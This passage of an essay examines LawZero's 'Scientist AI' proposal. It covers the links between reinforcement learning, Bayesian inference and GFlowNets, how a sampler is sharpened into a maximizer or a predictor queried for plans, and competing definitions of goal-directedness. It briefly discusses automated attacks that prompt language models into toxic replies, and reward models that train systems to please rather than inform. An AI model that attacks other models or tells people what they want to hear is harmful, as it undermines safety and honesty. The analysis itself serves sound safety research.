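For plans with several steps, Levine works backward from the last step, computing for each situation the probability that every step from there on is optimal. The logarithm of this probability is a "soft" version of the situation's *value*, the reinforcement learning term for how much reward lies ahead.

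The posterior over actions also minimizes *F*, the sum of the KL divergence from the prior and the misfit with the data. Here actions replace hypotheses and success replaces the data, so lowering *F* means raising the average reward while staying near the prior. If the prior is uniform, staying near it means keeping the policy's *entropy* high, where entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The inferred policy therefore has the highest sum of average reward and entropy, and searching for such policies is called *entropy-regularized* or maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

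| How Ana chooses | Average reward | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the train | −0.105 | 0 | −0.105 |
| Equal chances | −1.034 | 1.099 | 0.065 |
| Posterior (60%, 33%, 7%) | −0.448 | 0.853 | 0.405 |

Larger rewards make the entropy matter less. Levine controls this with a *temperature* that divides the reward. As the temperature approaches zero, the solution approaches that of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which Ana always takes the train.

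### Where good luck gets in the way

The match between planning and inference is exact only if each action has only one possible result. Suppose a safe option has a reward of −1, while a gamble has a reward of 0 half the time and −10 the other half, for a much worse average of −5. Conditioning on success gives the safe option a weight of exp(−1), or 0.368, and the gamble almost exactly 0.5, nearly all of it from the cases where the gamble paid off. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the gamble has a probability of 58%.

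This is a reasonable belief about the past, since someone who knows only that things went well should suspect a lucky gamble, but it is bad advice. Levine explains that the inference treats the agent as if it had some control over chance events, so the resulting policy seeks out risks. The remedy is to hold the probabilities of chance events at their real values and vary only the policy. The weights then become exp(−1) and exp(−5), and the safe option gets 98% of the probability. Levine shows that this is still variational inference, with a restricted family of distributions.

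So a planner needs to know which quantities the agent gets to choose, and Bayes' rule does not use that information. Ana's problem avoids the difficulty because success there is a single yes-or-no event, so conditioning on it ranks the options by their true chances. Planning is harder still if the agent must learn how its surroundings work while acting. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) presents K-learning, a modification of the framework for that case. These are real differences between inference and planning, but they give a defender of the Scientist AI little support because the repairs are small and well known.

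### The version used on language models

Developers who fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty from the reward for straying too far from the original model, measured by KL divergence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) proves that the best policy under this rule gives each output *x* a probability proportional to

(probability of *x* under the original model) × exp(reward of *x* / β),

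where β sets the strength of the penalty. The original model serves as the prior, and the reward plays the part of the evidence.

Suppose a model has learned bad habits from its training text and recommends hitchhiking 60% of the time, the bus 30% and the train 10%. With Ana's rewards and β = 1, fine-tuning would ideally move it to 20%, 50% and 30%. With β = 1/5, it would recommend the train 86% of the time. The update with β = 1 is milder and leaves much of the original habit in place, which some designers want. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a work on the risks of using models that only predict, says developers often don't want a model to maximize its reward without limit. It also notes that in practice an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. The formula describes the result of training to completion,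 and real training may stop well before that.

*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman et al., 2025), which Bengio co-wrote, describes reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as equivalent to amortized variational inference when the model learns from its own current outputs. The same training run can therefore be called either reinforcement learning or inference. LawZero also uses the term "amortized inference" for its own approach.

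### GFlowNets as reinforcement learning

In the wilted-plant example, a GFlowNet had to produce "dry soil alone", "aphids alone" and "both" in proportion to scores of 1, 2 and 5. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning can nearly do this. If the policy's reward for finishing an explanation is the logarithm of its score, each path gets a probability proportional to the score at its end. Two paths lead to "both", so that explanation counts double, and the policy produces it 77% of the time instead of 62.5%.

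The paper that introduced GFlowNets noted this bias and concluded that the two methods agree only if there is a single way to build each object. In *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023) proved that they also agree when there are several ways, provided the policy receives an extra reward at each step equal to the logarithm of that step's probability under the backward policy. For the plant, adding the second cause adds a reward of log ½, or about −0.69. This halves the weight of each path to "both", which brings their total back to 5.

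With these rewards, the best reinforcement learning policy matches the GFlowNet's forward policy at every step. The value of a state is the logarithm of the amount of water flowing through it, so the start has value log 8 and "aphids" has value log 4.5.

The theorem holds only if the backward policy stays fixed, later rewards count as much as earlier ones, entropy has a weight of exactly 1, and each step has only one possible result. A program that adds causes to a list meets the last condition. An earlier comparison had found reinforcement learning a poor substitute for GFlowNets, but according to Tiapkin and colleagues, that comparison left out the extra rewards and did not keep the entropy weight at 1. When they properly adapted an existing reinforcement learning algorithm and tested it on grids, molecules and strings of bits, it was competitive with the established GFlowNet losses and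 sometimes better.

*Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024), which Bengio also co-wrote, extends the correction to rewards given at intermediate steps. It also shows that trajectory balance, the loss from the plant example, is equivalent to Path Consistency Learning, a reinforcement learning method from 2017, once the reward is corrected. It summarizes the earlier theorem as showing that GFlowNets and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning are "one and the same, up to a correction of the reward function". Ordinary language models don't need the correction, because they write from left to right and so have only one path to each text.

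LawZero therefore can't base a safety claim on GFlowNets being something other than reinforcement learning. But the theorem also shows how harmless reinforcement learning can be. In the plant example, the "agent" acts by adding causes to a list, and the list is its whole environment. Its reward is higher for explanations that fit the evidence better, and nothing it does affects the plant. The requirements that Bengio and colleagues set out in July 2026 rule out reinforcement learning with a reward that creates a preference about the future state of the world, and the reward in the plant example doesn't create one.

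### Turning a sampler into a maximizer

Changing the exponent on the scores can alone remove most of the difference between a system that samples in proportion to a score and one that always chooses the maximum, even though sampling seems gentler. Raising the plant scores to the fourth power makes them 1, 16 and 625, so a perfect GFlowNet produces "both" about 97% of the time.

Researchers do this routinely. In their molecule experiments, Tiapkin and colleagues used exponents from 4 to 16. With an exponent of 16, the plant sampler would give some other answer about once in 2.3 million draws. Designers need large exponents because there are so many possible molecules. If one molecule scores 5 and a million others each score 1, plain proportional sampling finds the best one about once in 200,000 draws. An exponent of 8 raises that to 28% of draws, and an exponent of 16 to almost all of them.

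In an inference problem, the exponent has only one correct value. Raising prior times likelihood to the fourth power counts each of them four times, so a system that reported 97% for "both" would be overconfident. If the score measures how desirable something is, however, no exponent is correct, and a higher one gets the designer more of what they want. The exponent is therefore worth checking in any system that is supposed to be doing inference.

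Sharpening can also happen after training. If a program draws five explanations from the original plant sampler and keeps the one with the highest score, it will end up with "both" 99% of the time. The sampler itself is as well calibrated as before.

In 2025 researchers began to apply sharpened scores of this kind to language models that reason at length. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained models of up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming with a loss based on trajectory balance. The target is the original model's probability times exp(β × reward), so β here multiplies the reward instead of dividing it. On six mathematics benchmarks, *FlowRL* reports average improvements of 5.1% over PPO and 10.0% over GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question. The trained models also produced a wider variety of solutions.

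The target distribution is extremely sharp, although Zhu and colleagues present this as matching a distribution instead of maximizing a reward. They set β to 15 and standardize the rewards within each group of eight answers. If half the answers are right, the right ones get about +1 and the wrong ones about −1. Leaving aside an adjustment for length, the target then multiplies the original model's odds of a right answer over a wrong one by e³⁰, or about ten trillion. Training doesn't reach this target, but a model that did would almost never answer wrongly if the original model had any real chance of answering correctly. The target still varies among right answers, weighting each by how likely the original model was to give it.

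Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, found that FlowRL doesn't need the small extra network it trains to estimate *Z*, the total of all the scores. When they replaced the network's output with random noise, average accuracy rose from 35.61% to 36.19%. The network also made training unstable. They instead estimate *Z* from the sampled answers, which makes the procedure nearly the same as GRPO in practice. They trained models of up to 235 billion parameters this way, and a model with 14 billion parameters reached a rating of 2048 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Their theorem describes the distribution at which training would settle, but they note that it doesn't guarantee training will reach it.

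Related work is growing quickly. *GFlowPO* (2026) uses a GFlowNet to search for effective prompts and lists earlier applications to puzzles, image generation and attacks on language models. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) offers a family of losses for tuning language models and other generative models.

### Asking a predictor for a plan

So far, someone has always trained the system on a reward. But a system trained only to predict can also produce plans if someone asks it which actions come before success.

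*Decision transformers*, a design from 2021, choose actions directly by predicting them. The network learns from recorded games to predict a player's next move, given the game so far and the points the player went on to score. To get it to play well, the user enters a high number of points, and a program makes whatever move the network predicts. The goal of scoring well comes from the number the user enters, since the network learned only to predict moves.

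*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to modern language-model agents. The prior is the usual behaviour of an agent that can be queried but not retrained. A program runs several attempts at a task in parallel. At certain steps, a second model forecasts how much more reward each attempt will earn, and the program tends to drop attempts with poor forecasts and copy those with good ones. With enough attempts, those that remain are approximately a sample from the posterior given high reward.

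Hwang and colleagues tested the method on simulated online shopping, science experiments and a crafting game. It did better than prompting alone and, with enough computation, better than agents trained by GRPO. They trained only the forecaster, which learned to predict later rewards from recorded attempts by the unmodified agent. The training minimized squared error, so it was a plain prediction task. This is strong evidence for the critics, because an accurate forecaster, an existing agent and a short sampling program can match the results of reinforcement learning on the agent itself.

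LawZero's Predictor could serve as the forecaster, and someone could also ask it for a plan directly. For example, they could ask for the probability of the statement "Ana takes the train" given the context "Ana catches her flight". Given the figures above, the correct answer is 60%. A Predictor that gave a different number to avoid helping with plans would be less accurate.

Plans obtained in this way can be bad. For example, doctors might give a drug that does nothing to 50 mildly ill patients and not to 50 severely ill ones. If 45 of the mild patients and 15 of the severe ones recover, someone who asks what the recovered patients took will correctly learn that 75% of them took the drug. But giving it to all 100 patients would leave the recovery rate at 60%.

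Fraud causes a similar problem. Suppose 2% of research teams fake their results and always report a breakthrough, while 1% of the honest teams report a real one. If a team reports a breakthrough, there is a 67% chance that it cheated. That prediction is accurate, but anyone who used the most probable method to get a breakthrough of their own would be committing fraud.

LawZero's design includes measures against both mistakes. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to learn from questions about interventions, meaning what would happen if someone *did* something, which would reveal that the drug is useless. They also separate facts from reports, so a user can ask about teams that *made* a breakthrough instead of teams that said they did. LawZero introduced these features to make the Predictor accurate and honest, but they would also make it a better source of plans.

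### Evidence or a wish, belief or action

One can accept all of this mathematics and still defend the Scientist AI by arguing that the algorithm is neutral. On this view, the danger depends on whether the score measures how well something fits the evidence or how desirable it is, and on whether someone treats the sample as a belief or carries it out as an action. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* describes both kinds of score in one research programme. One GFlowNet samples causal models that explain the experimental data, and another samples molecules that might make good drugs.

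| | Someone reads the sample | A program carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| **The score measures evidence** | A diagnosis of the plant | A machine that does what an expert would probably do |
| **The score measures a wish** | A list of promising molecules for chemists to consider | An agent pursuing a goal |

The table separates the clear cases well, but Ana's trip shows that we can't always tell from the probabilities alone which row applies. They are 60%, 33% and 7% whether we *know* that she caught her flight or only *suppose* it. Her success is evidence in the first case, but in the second it is an outcome we want and are treating as evidence.

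LawZero's design keeps these two apart during training. A hoped-for success can get into the dataset only through a false record. But a query's context can be any supposition, including a hoped-for success. The wish then comes from the person asking, after training, and nobody has adjusted the network's weights to get Ana to the airport. This is a substantial point in LawZero's favour, though it concerns only goals that arise inside the Predictor.

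Mathematics problems are harder to classify. In the work on language models described earlier, Hu and colleagues treated a known answer as evidence and inferred the reasoning that led to it. Zhu and colleagues rewarded reasoning that reaches the right answer, which sounds more like pursuing a goal. But both approaches aim at nearly the same thing, the original model's reasoning conditioned on reaching that answer, if the reward is large enough and depends only on whether the answer is right. It seems more useful to ask whether the output can change what the score measures. Bartoldson and colleagues applied one loss to three tasks that differ in just this respect.

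| Task | What earns a high score | Can the output change what the score measures? |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | The final answer matches the known one | No |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | A model of human preferences rates the summary highly | No, but pleasing text can score well even if it is inaccurate |
| Prompts that attack another language model | A classifier finds the other model's reply toxic | Yes, because the prompt brings about the reply |

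A model's output can't change the answer to a sum, so the mathematics score is close to an epistemic target. The attack score is a world target on a small scale, since it depends on how another system responds. Developers run such attacks to find weaknesses before other people do, and GFlowNet-style losses work well for this. Liu and colleagues report average first-attempt success rates of 82.5% and 79.5% on two standard collections of harmful requests. Asking whether the output can change the score isn't sufficient either. The summaries are scored by a fixed model that the output can't influence, yet that score can still train a system to say what people like to hear.

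Whether a sample is a belief or an action depends on how it is used after the algorithm finishes. Ana learns something when she reads that the train is the most probable route to success, but if a program reads the same result and buys the ticket, the system has acted. There are also cases in between, such as a person who follows every recommendation without thinking. The sampler's computation is the same in all these cases.

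The critics are therefore right that the algorithm alone doesn't show whether a system is safe. A system that looks for the best way to attack another model could also be described as "Bayesian", "trained toward the posterior" or "based on GFlowNets". But the shared mathematics doesn't show that a trained Predictor has wishes of its own, just as it doesn't show that a GFlowNet diagnosing a plant wants a particular diagnosis. To assess a particular system, a reviewer would need to know what its score measures, how sharply the designers have set it, who supplies the suppositions and what the surrounding code does with the samples.

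## What makes a system goal-directed

Whether a trained Predictor could have goals of its own depends on what counts as a goal. Researchers have proposed several definitions, which classify even simple machines differently. Seven examples show the differences: a thermostat, a weather model, a chess engine, a classifier that estimates whether a patient is ill, the same classifier with double weight on illness, a network that predicts the next word of a text, and an ideal estimator that reports exact posterior probabilities. LawZero needs a definition under which the ideal estimator has no goal, however intelligent it is.

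### LawZero's three pillars

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues, building on ideas from David Krueger and Max Tegmark, divided agency into three pillars, each a matter of degree. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and to favour behaviour that serves them. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs all three to be dangerous, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. Their design limits affordances and tries to eliminate goals without limiting intelligence.

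According to Fornasiere and colleagues, having a goal means breaking a symmetry by favouring one outcome in the environment over another, all else being equal. A chess engine does this because it plays to win. A programmer could make the same engine play to lose by reversing the sign of its evaluations, and the rules of chess don't determine which version to build. On this view, having a goal requires a choice between that goal and a plausible alternative, such as its opposite.

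The 2025 paper adds that a goal requires a persistent state to keep track of what the system values. This doesn't rule out goals in a Predictor that keeps no memory between queries, because a trained network's weights persist from one query to the next. Similarly, a chess engine can evaluate every position from scratch and still play to win each time, because the objective of winning is fixed in its code.

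### Goals as aids to prediction

Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, we are justified in ascribing beliefs and goals to a system if doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps us guess what bears will do as the climate changes, whatever happens inside a bear's head. Ascribing a goal to a thermostat helps little, because we can predict its behaviour as easily by saying that a switch closes below 20°C as by saying that it wants the room at 20°C.

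*Agents and Devices* (2018), by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, turns this comparison into a calculation. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, the method uses Bayes' rule to find the probability that an observed system is an agent pursuing some goal rather than "just a device". It gives simpler goals a higher prior and allows for some random actions. It should classify a strong chess engine as an agent, because "it plays to win" is a much shorter description than a list of the engine's moves in every position.

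MacDermott and colleagues propose measuring goal-directedness by how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume it pursues a certain goal than if we guess at random. For a single choice, they assume the system follows the same softened rule as Ana's choice of transport, so each action's probability is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and a larger β means the system pursues the goal more competently.

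In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves toward it 80% of the time. If getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, the rule fits best when β = log 2, where it also predicts that the mouse moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is −0.50. For random guessing the average is −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness toward cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

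Two features of the measure matter for LawZero. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect. They also warn that the score depends heavily on which outcomes we consider. If we allow any goal about a system's own actions, every system that acts deterministically gets the highest score. They therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes.

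### Goals as sensitivity to effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit fits this definition, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider.

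They also use a mouse, this time on ice. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so heading right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, heading right gets it only 30% of the time. A mouse that has learned of the change will head left, which shows that it was heading right *because* of the cheese.

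The thermostat fails this test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer adapts.

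This is a problem for using the definition as a safety test. A frozen policy produced by reinforcement learning is the kind of system LawZero worries about, and it can keep doing what training rewarded without counting as an agent by itself. A Predictor could also pass the test just because its weights no longer change. Kenton and colleagues say that the relevant notion of agency often includes the process that created the system.

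Kenton and colleagues object that the method in *Agents and Devices* considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake the rock for an agent. The method also has little basis for telling agents from non-agents in very simple cases, where any behaviour already has a short description. MacDermott and colleagues object that the answer given by the method in *Discovering Agents* can depend on how someone draws the causal diagram. For example, only one of two essentially equivalent diagrams of the mouse's situation reveals an agent.

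The table applies the definitions to all seven systems. LawZero's papers discuss the chess engine, the classifiers and the next-word predictor, and Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat. The other entries are inferences from the definitions.

| System | LawZero | Intentional stance | *Agents and Devices* | MacDermott and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues (finished system alone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
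| Thermostat | Yes, for a set temperature | Slightly | Probably a device | Yes, for room temperature | No |
| Weather model | No | For accuracy at most | Probably a device | Zero for the weather | No |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | Agent | Yes, for winning | Yes, if it works out moves from rules it is given |
| Plain classifier | No | For accuracy at most | Probably a device | Zero for illness, high for its own score | No |
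| Double-weighted classifier | Yes | For accuracy at most | Probably a device | Zero for illness, high for its own score | No |
| Next-word predictor | No, until someone tunes it or prompts it to pursue a goal | Yes, when it continues an agent's text | Depends on the text | Trivially, for its own text | Only if it adapts to changes it reads about |
| Ideal posterior estimator | No | For accuracy | Probably a device | Zero for what it cannot affect, high for its own score | No |

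Only LawZero's definition clearly separates the two classifiers.

### The classifier with double weight

Fornasiere and colleagues see no goal in the plain classifier. They regard log likelihood, the score it learns from, as "a natural consequence of making observations". But they say a classifier that puts double weight on one class does have a preference.

The medical test from earlier shows the effect of the weight. Of 981 people who test positive, 90 are ill. Training by log likelihood penalizes the classifier by −log of the probability it gave to the true outcome. For a positive test, the probability of illness that minimizes the average penalty is 90/981, or 9.2%. Doubling the penalties for ill patients raises it to 180/(180 + 891), or 16.8%.

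Swapping the labels "ill" and "well" throughout the data shows the broken symmetry. The plain classifier now reports a 90.8% chance of "ill", exactly the chance it gave "well" before the swap. The double-weighted classifier reports a 95.2% chance of "ill", but it gave "well" only 83.2% before. So the plain classifier treats the two labels differently only because the patients differ, while the double weighting adds a difference that doesn't come from the patients.

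LawZero calls the plain objective natural because of a result in Richardson's *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph* (2022). Suppose someone believes that a patient has a 9.2% chance of being ill, and then learns that the patient is ill. Richardson proves that, on a general measure of inconsistency between beliefs, the conflict between these two beliefs equals −log 0.092, or about 2.39, which is the log-likelihood penalty. If the patient turns out to be well, the conflict is only about 0.10. For a whole dataset, the conflict equals the usual training loss, apart from a constant, if the person places unlimited confidence in the data. Deriving the loss this way doesn't require adding a preference for any outcome.

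However, the theorem works for any dataset. Applying it to a dataset in which every ill patient appears twice gives the double-weighted loss. Richardson also derives squared error and measures of accuracy this way, each from different assumptions, and remarks that every loss in use "implicitly represents different values". So the derivation shows which beliefs a loss corresponds to, but not whether anyone holds those beliefs or adopted the loss for some other reason.

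Someone might double the weight because a missed illness can kill, and the weight would then reflect a preference about what happens to patients. A statistician might double it because ill people were half as likely as healthy people to get into the dataset. The weight would then correct the evidence, and 16.8% would be the accurate answer. The trained network could be identical in both cases. LawZero is right that the weight can reflect a preference, but whether it does depends on facts about the patients and the designer that nobody could find by examining the network.

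The definition by Kenton and colleagues also captures this difference if we count the designers as part of the system. A designer who chose the weight because of the harm done by missed illness would change it if a new treatment made late diagnosis harmless, but the statistician would not.

### Whether accuracy is a goal

Critics can object that LawZero's Predictor, though described as disinterested, has a preference for accuracy. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* comes close to granting this when it attributes the Predictor's power to "disinterest in anything other than accuracy of its predictions over previous observations". Accuracy also passes the test of having a plausible opposite. A programmer can train a classifier to be as wrong as possible by reversing the sign of its loss, which is as easy as reversing the sign of a chess engine's evaluation.

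The measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose seems to support the critics. Suppose the plain classifier and the double-weighted classifier each have to report a whole percentage from 1 to 99. Each gives the single best report for its own score, so its goal-directedness toward that score is log 99, or about 4.6, the maximum. But this is close to the trivial case that MacDermott and colleagues warn about, in which any system without randomness counts as pursuing some goal that concerns its own outputs.

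LawZero can reply that accuracy about fixed records is not an outcome in the environment. When the classifier changes its report from 50% to 9.2%, its score improves, but the patients and their records stay the same. A chess engine gets a better result only by changing what happens on the board. This reply depends on the words "previous observations". If the score depended on events that the reports could influence, accuracy would become an outcome the system could bring about.

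The critics are right that training favours accuracy, and LawZero would do better to say that the Predictor has no preference *about the world*, not that it has none at all. Conceding this does not weaken Premise 1 of LawZero's argument, which concerns only outputs selected for their effects on the world.

### How the prior and the data can carry a preference

A harder objection to answer is that other choices break symmetries too. The double-weighted classifier reports 16.8% because of a weight in its loss, but we can get the same figure without changing the loss, either by entering every ill patient in the dataset twice or by applying Bayes' rule with a prior that doubles the odds of illness from 1:99 to 2:99. LawZero counts the extra weight on illness as a preference when it comes from the loss, but it looks like evidence when it comes from the data and like a belief when it comes from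 the prior.

There is also no obvious neutral prior. LawZero favours one that halves a theory's probability for each extra bit in its description, but the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. In the earlier example, two theories fit the data equally well but disagree about whether a chemical will poison a river. If the poisoning theory takes 10 bits and the other takes 12, the probability of poisoning is 80%, but it drops to 20% in a language where the lengths are swapped. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues called the choice of language an important question and left it open.

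Evidence can overcome such differences. Two independent observations that each favour one theory by 2 to 1 cancel a two-bit disadvantage, so the language hardly matters when there is plenty of data. It matters most for rare or unprecedented hazards, where a guardrail would also be most valuable.

LawZero's main reply is that the prior and the data should be neutral in a particular sense. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues called for a broad prior over causal models, for example one based on description length. Updating that prior on a fixed dataset never takes into account whether releasing the resulting predictions would have good or bad effects. They also expect that, under a broad prior, few of the possible causal models contain the coordinated machinery needed for a difficult harmful plan.

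They require that nobody has selected the data records to produce a particular effect once the predictions are released. They believe that such selection would be difficult, especially after contextualization has separated facts from reports, and very unlikely to happen by accident. They don't try to prove this, and their analysis doesn't cover deliberately engineered priors and datasets.

They also consider a posterior that contains a model of a malicious agent. Suppose the best explanation of some odd records is that a saboteur planted them. The posterior can include the saboteur without having the saboteur's aims, just as a detective can work out a criminal's plan without sharing it. It should also assign high probability to the harms the saboteur plans, which would make the guardrail more cautious. This seems right if the prior gives explanations involving a saboteur a fair probability.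 A prior biased against them would also remove the extra caution.

These replies show that nobody needs to choose a prior for its effects, but not that a prior can be even-handed between outcomes. Bengio and colleagues don't claim that it can. Their formal test of neutrality compares the Predictor with the prior, so they describe the result as neutrality "only up to the evenness of the prior". They point out that a prior that gave one outcome all the probability, when several were possible, could also pass. Under LawZero's definition, then, the ideal posterior estimator adds no preference, though it may have started with one.

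### Measuring goals from behaviour

A good measure of goal-directedness could settle some of this by experiment, but the methods are at an early stage. MacDermott and colleagues tested their method on a 40-square grid, where an agent has to reach a goal square without stepping onto a cliff while wind sometimes blows it off course. The agent's score for the best-fitting goal was 26.1 when 10% of its moves were random and about 0.1 when 90% were.

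They also made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to three. The score for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8 because many more ways of behaving now succeeded, so success was weaker evidence of purpose. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed above 32 because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares. An investigator who tested only for the official goal would have underestimated how purposeful the agent was.

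One of their theorems could help with auditing. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it must appear at least as goal-directed toward the nearer outcome as toward the distant one. Suppose a Predictor can influence next year's events only through what its readers believe tomorrow. Any goal it had for next year would then show up at least as strongly in tomorrow's beliefs, so an auditor could look for it without waiting a year. The auditor would still need to try different ways of answering and record their effects, and that is much harder to do in a society than in a grid.

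Bellot and colleagues show that there are limits to what observation can reveal, even in principle. In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, knowing that one works 60% of the time on its usual patients and the other 40%. Some new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the AI has seen. Under the first model, the usually better treatment works 80% of the time for these new patients and the alternative works 20% of the time. Under the second, the figures are 40% and 80%, so the AI would switch treatments. Nobody can tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it uses.

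Neither study compares a predictor with an agent. The grid experiments measured agents following known rewards or moving at random, and the theorems of Bellot and colleagues assume that the system maximizes some utility. The studies therefore provide no evidence that training for accuracy produces less goal-directed systems than reinforcement learning does.

### The ideal posterior estimator

Under the intentional stance, the ideal estimator has accuracy as its goal. Nobody could calculate its posterior for a hard question, so the most useful way to predict its answer is to assume it will report whatever the evidence best supports. In *Agents and Devices*, it would probably count as a device, because the prior, the data and Bayes' rule already determine every answer and a goal would add nothing to the description. It has no goal under LawZero's definition either, if we accept its prior as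 the neutral starting point. The remaining two definitions give conflicting answers.

Suppose it rains on half of all days. Each evening a program publishes a forecast of "rain" or "dry" that is always correct, and its readers carry umbrellas if the forecast is "rain". This is the same problem as the mouse and the cheese, with the weather in place of the cheese's position, so the program's goal-directedness toward having its readers properly equipped is 0.69, the highest possible score. A second program, built to make sure readers have umbrellas when they need them, would publish the same forecasts and get the same score. By the measure of MacDermott and colleagues, an honest forecaster can score as fully goal-directed toward an outcome just because honest forecasts are useful.

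If the readers started carrying umbrellas only when the forecast was "dry", the program built to serve them would, once it learned of this, publish "dry" before rainy days, while a program that reports the posterior would still publish "rain". The definition by Kenton and colleagues counts only the program built to serve readers as an agent, at least if we leave out the process that created each program. If we include it, the process of training a network toward the posterior is also an agent of a kind, since a different scoring formula would have produced different answers. But its goal would be to score well on fixed records. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing systems under changes of this sort might separate true goals from accidental ones, but they leave this to future work.

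The test needs care because some questions are about the effects of a forecast. Suppose someone asks whether readers will carry umbrellas after the program publishes "rain". The correct answer changes from yes to no if the readers start doing the opposite of what the forecast suggests. LawZero says in a footnote that a system "cares" about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence its outputs in some way. Taken literally, this definition would include a Predictor that just answers such questions correctly, as LawZero wants it to. A tester who wants to find out whether a system chooses its answers for their effects has to change those effects without changing whether the answers are true.

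## Aiming at truth and aiming at an outcome

Philosophers have tested human belief in a similar way, using cases in which believing something changes the facts. They disagree about whether a rational person should simply fit their beliefs to the facts or should try to end up with accurate beliefs. These can require opposite things, even though they sound alike.

### Direction of fit

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gives the example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list has "butter" on it, he has made a mistake in the shop, and changing the list wouldn't correct it. If he buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record because they should change when they disagree with the world, so philosophers say that they have a *mind-to-world direction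 of fit*. Desires are like the list. We satisfy them by changing the world, so their direction of fit is *world-to-mind*.

In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein (2017) use the example to distinguish the value of an action, which depends on how well it makes the world match a desire, from the value of a belief, which depends on how accurate it is. Suppose God believes there is light when there isn't, and this belief causes light to appear. The belief is accurate once the light is there, but having produced the light doesn't make it a better belief.

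LawZero draws the same kind of distinction when it claims that an epistemic target differs in kind from a world target. Fornasiere and colleagues start from the idea that science describes what is and does not prescribe what ought to be, and they want the Predictor to work like the detective. The same word can appear on both the list and the record, just as the same three probabilities described Ana's trip whether we knew or only supposed that she caught her flight. The list and the record differ in whether the words or the world must change when the two disagree.

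But a detective who badly wants a correct record can also get one by talking the man into buying whatever the record already lists.

### Scoring beliefs by accuracy

Ordinary decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility. *Epistemic utility theory* instead treats accuracy as the utility to maximize, and uses this to justify rules for *credences*, or degrees of belief. It often goes with *veritism*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* defines, for graded beliefs, as the view that only accuracy has final epistemic value.

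A common measure of inaccuracy is squared error. A credence of 0.7 has an error of 0.09 if the statement is true and 0.49 if it is false. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely expects an error of 0.21 from a credence of 0.7 and 0.25 from 0.9, so they expect exaggerating to make them less accurate. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace used this kind of reasoning in 2006 to argue that updating by Bayes' rule is the only policy that maximizes expected accuracy, as Carr describes in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*.

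These arguments took for granted that having a belief doesn't affect the facts. In 2013 Greaves showed what can go wrong without that assumption.

### Emily and the children

In the case Greaves calls Imps, Emily sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child on the grass is *x*, each of the ten has a chance of 1 − *x*/2 of coming out to play. That chance is one half if she is certain that the child is there, and it rises to 1 if she can convince herself that the grass is empty.

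Suppose Emily adopts a credence of *y* in the child on the grass and matches her other ten credences to the chances that result. The child really is there, so that credence costs (1 − *y*)². Each of the others has an expected cost of (1 − *y*/2) × *y*/2. The total is

(1 − *y*)² + 10 × (1 − *y*/2) × *y*/2 = 1 + 3*y* − 1.5*y*².

| Credence in the child on the grass | Error about that child | Expected error about the other ten | Total |
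|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

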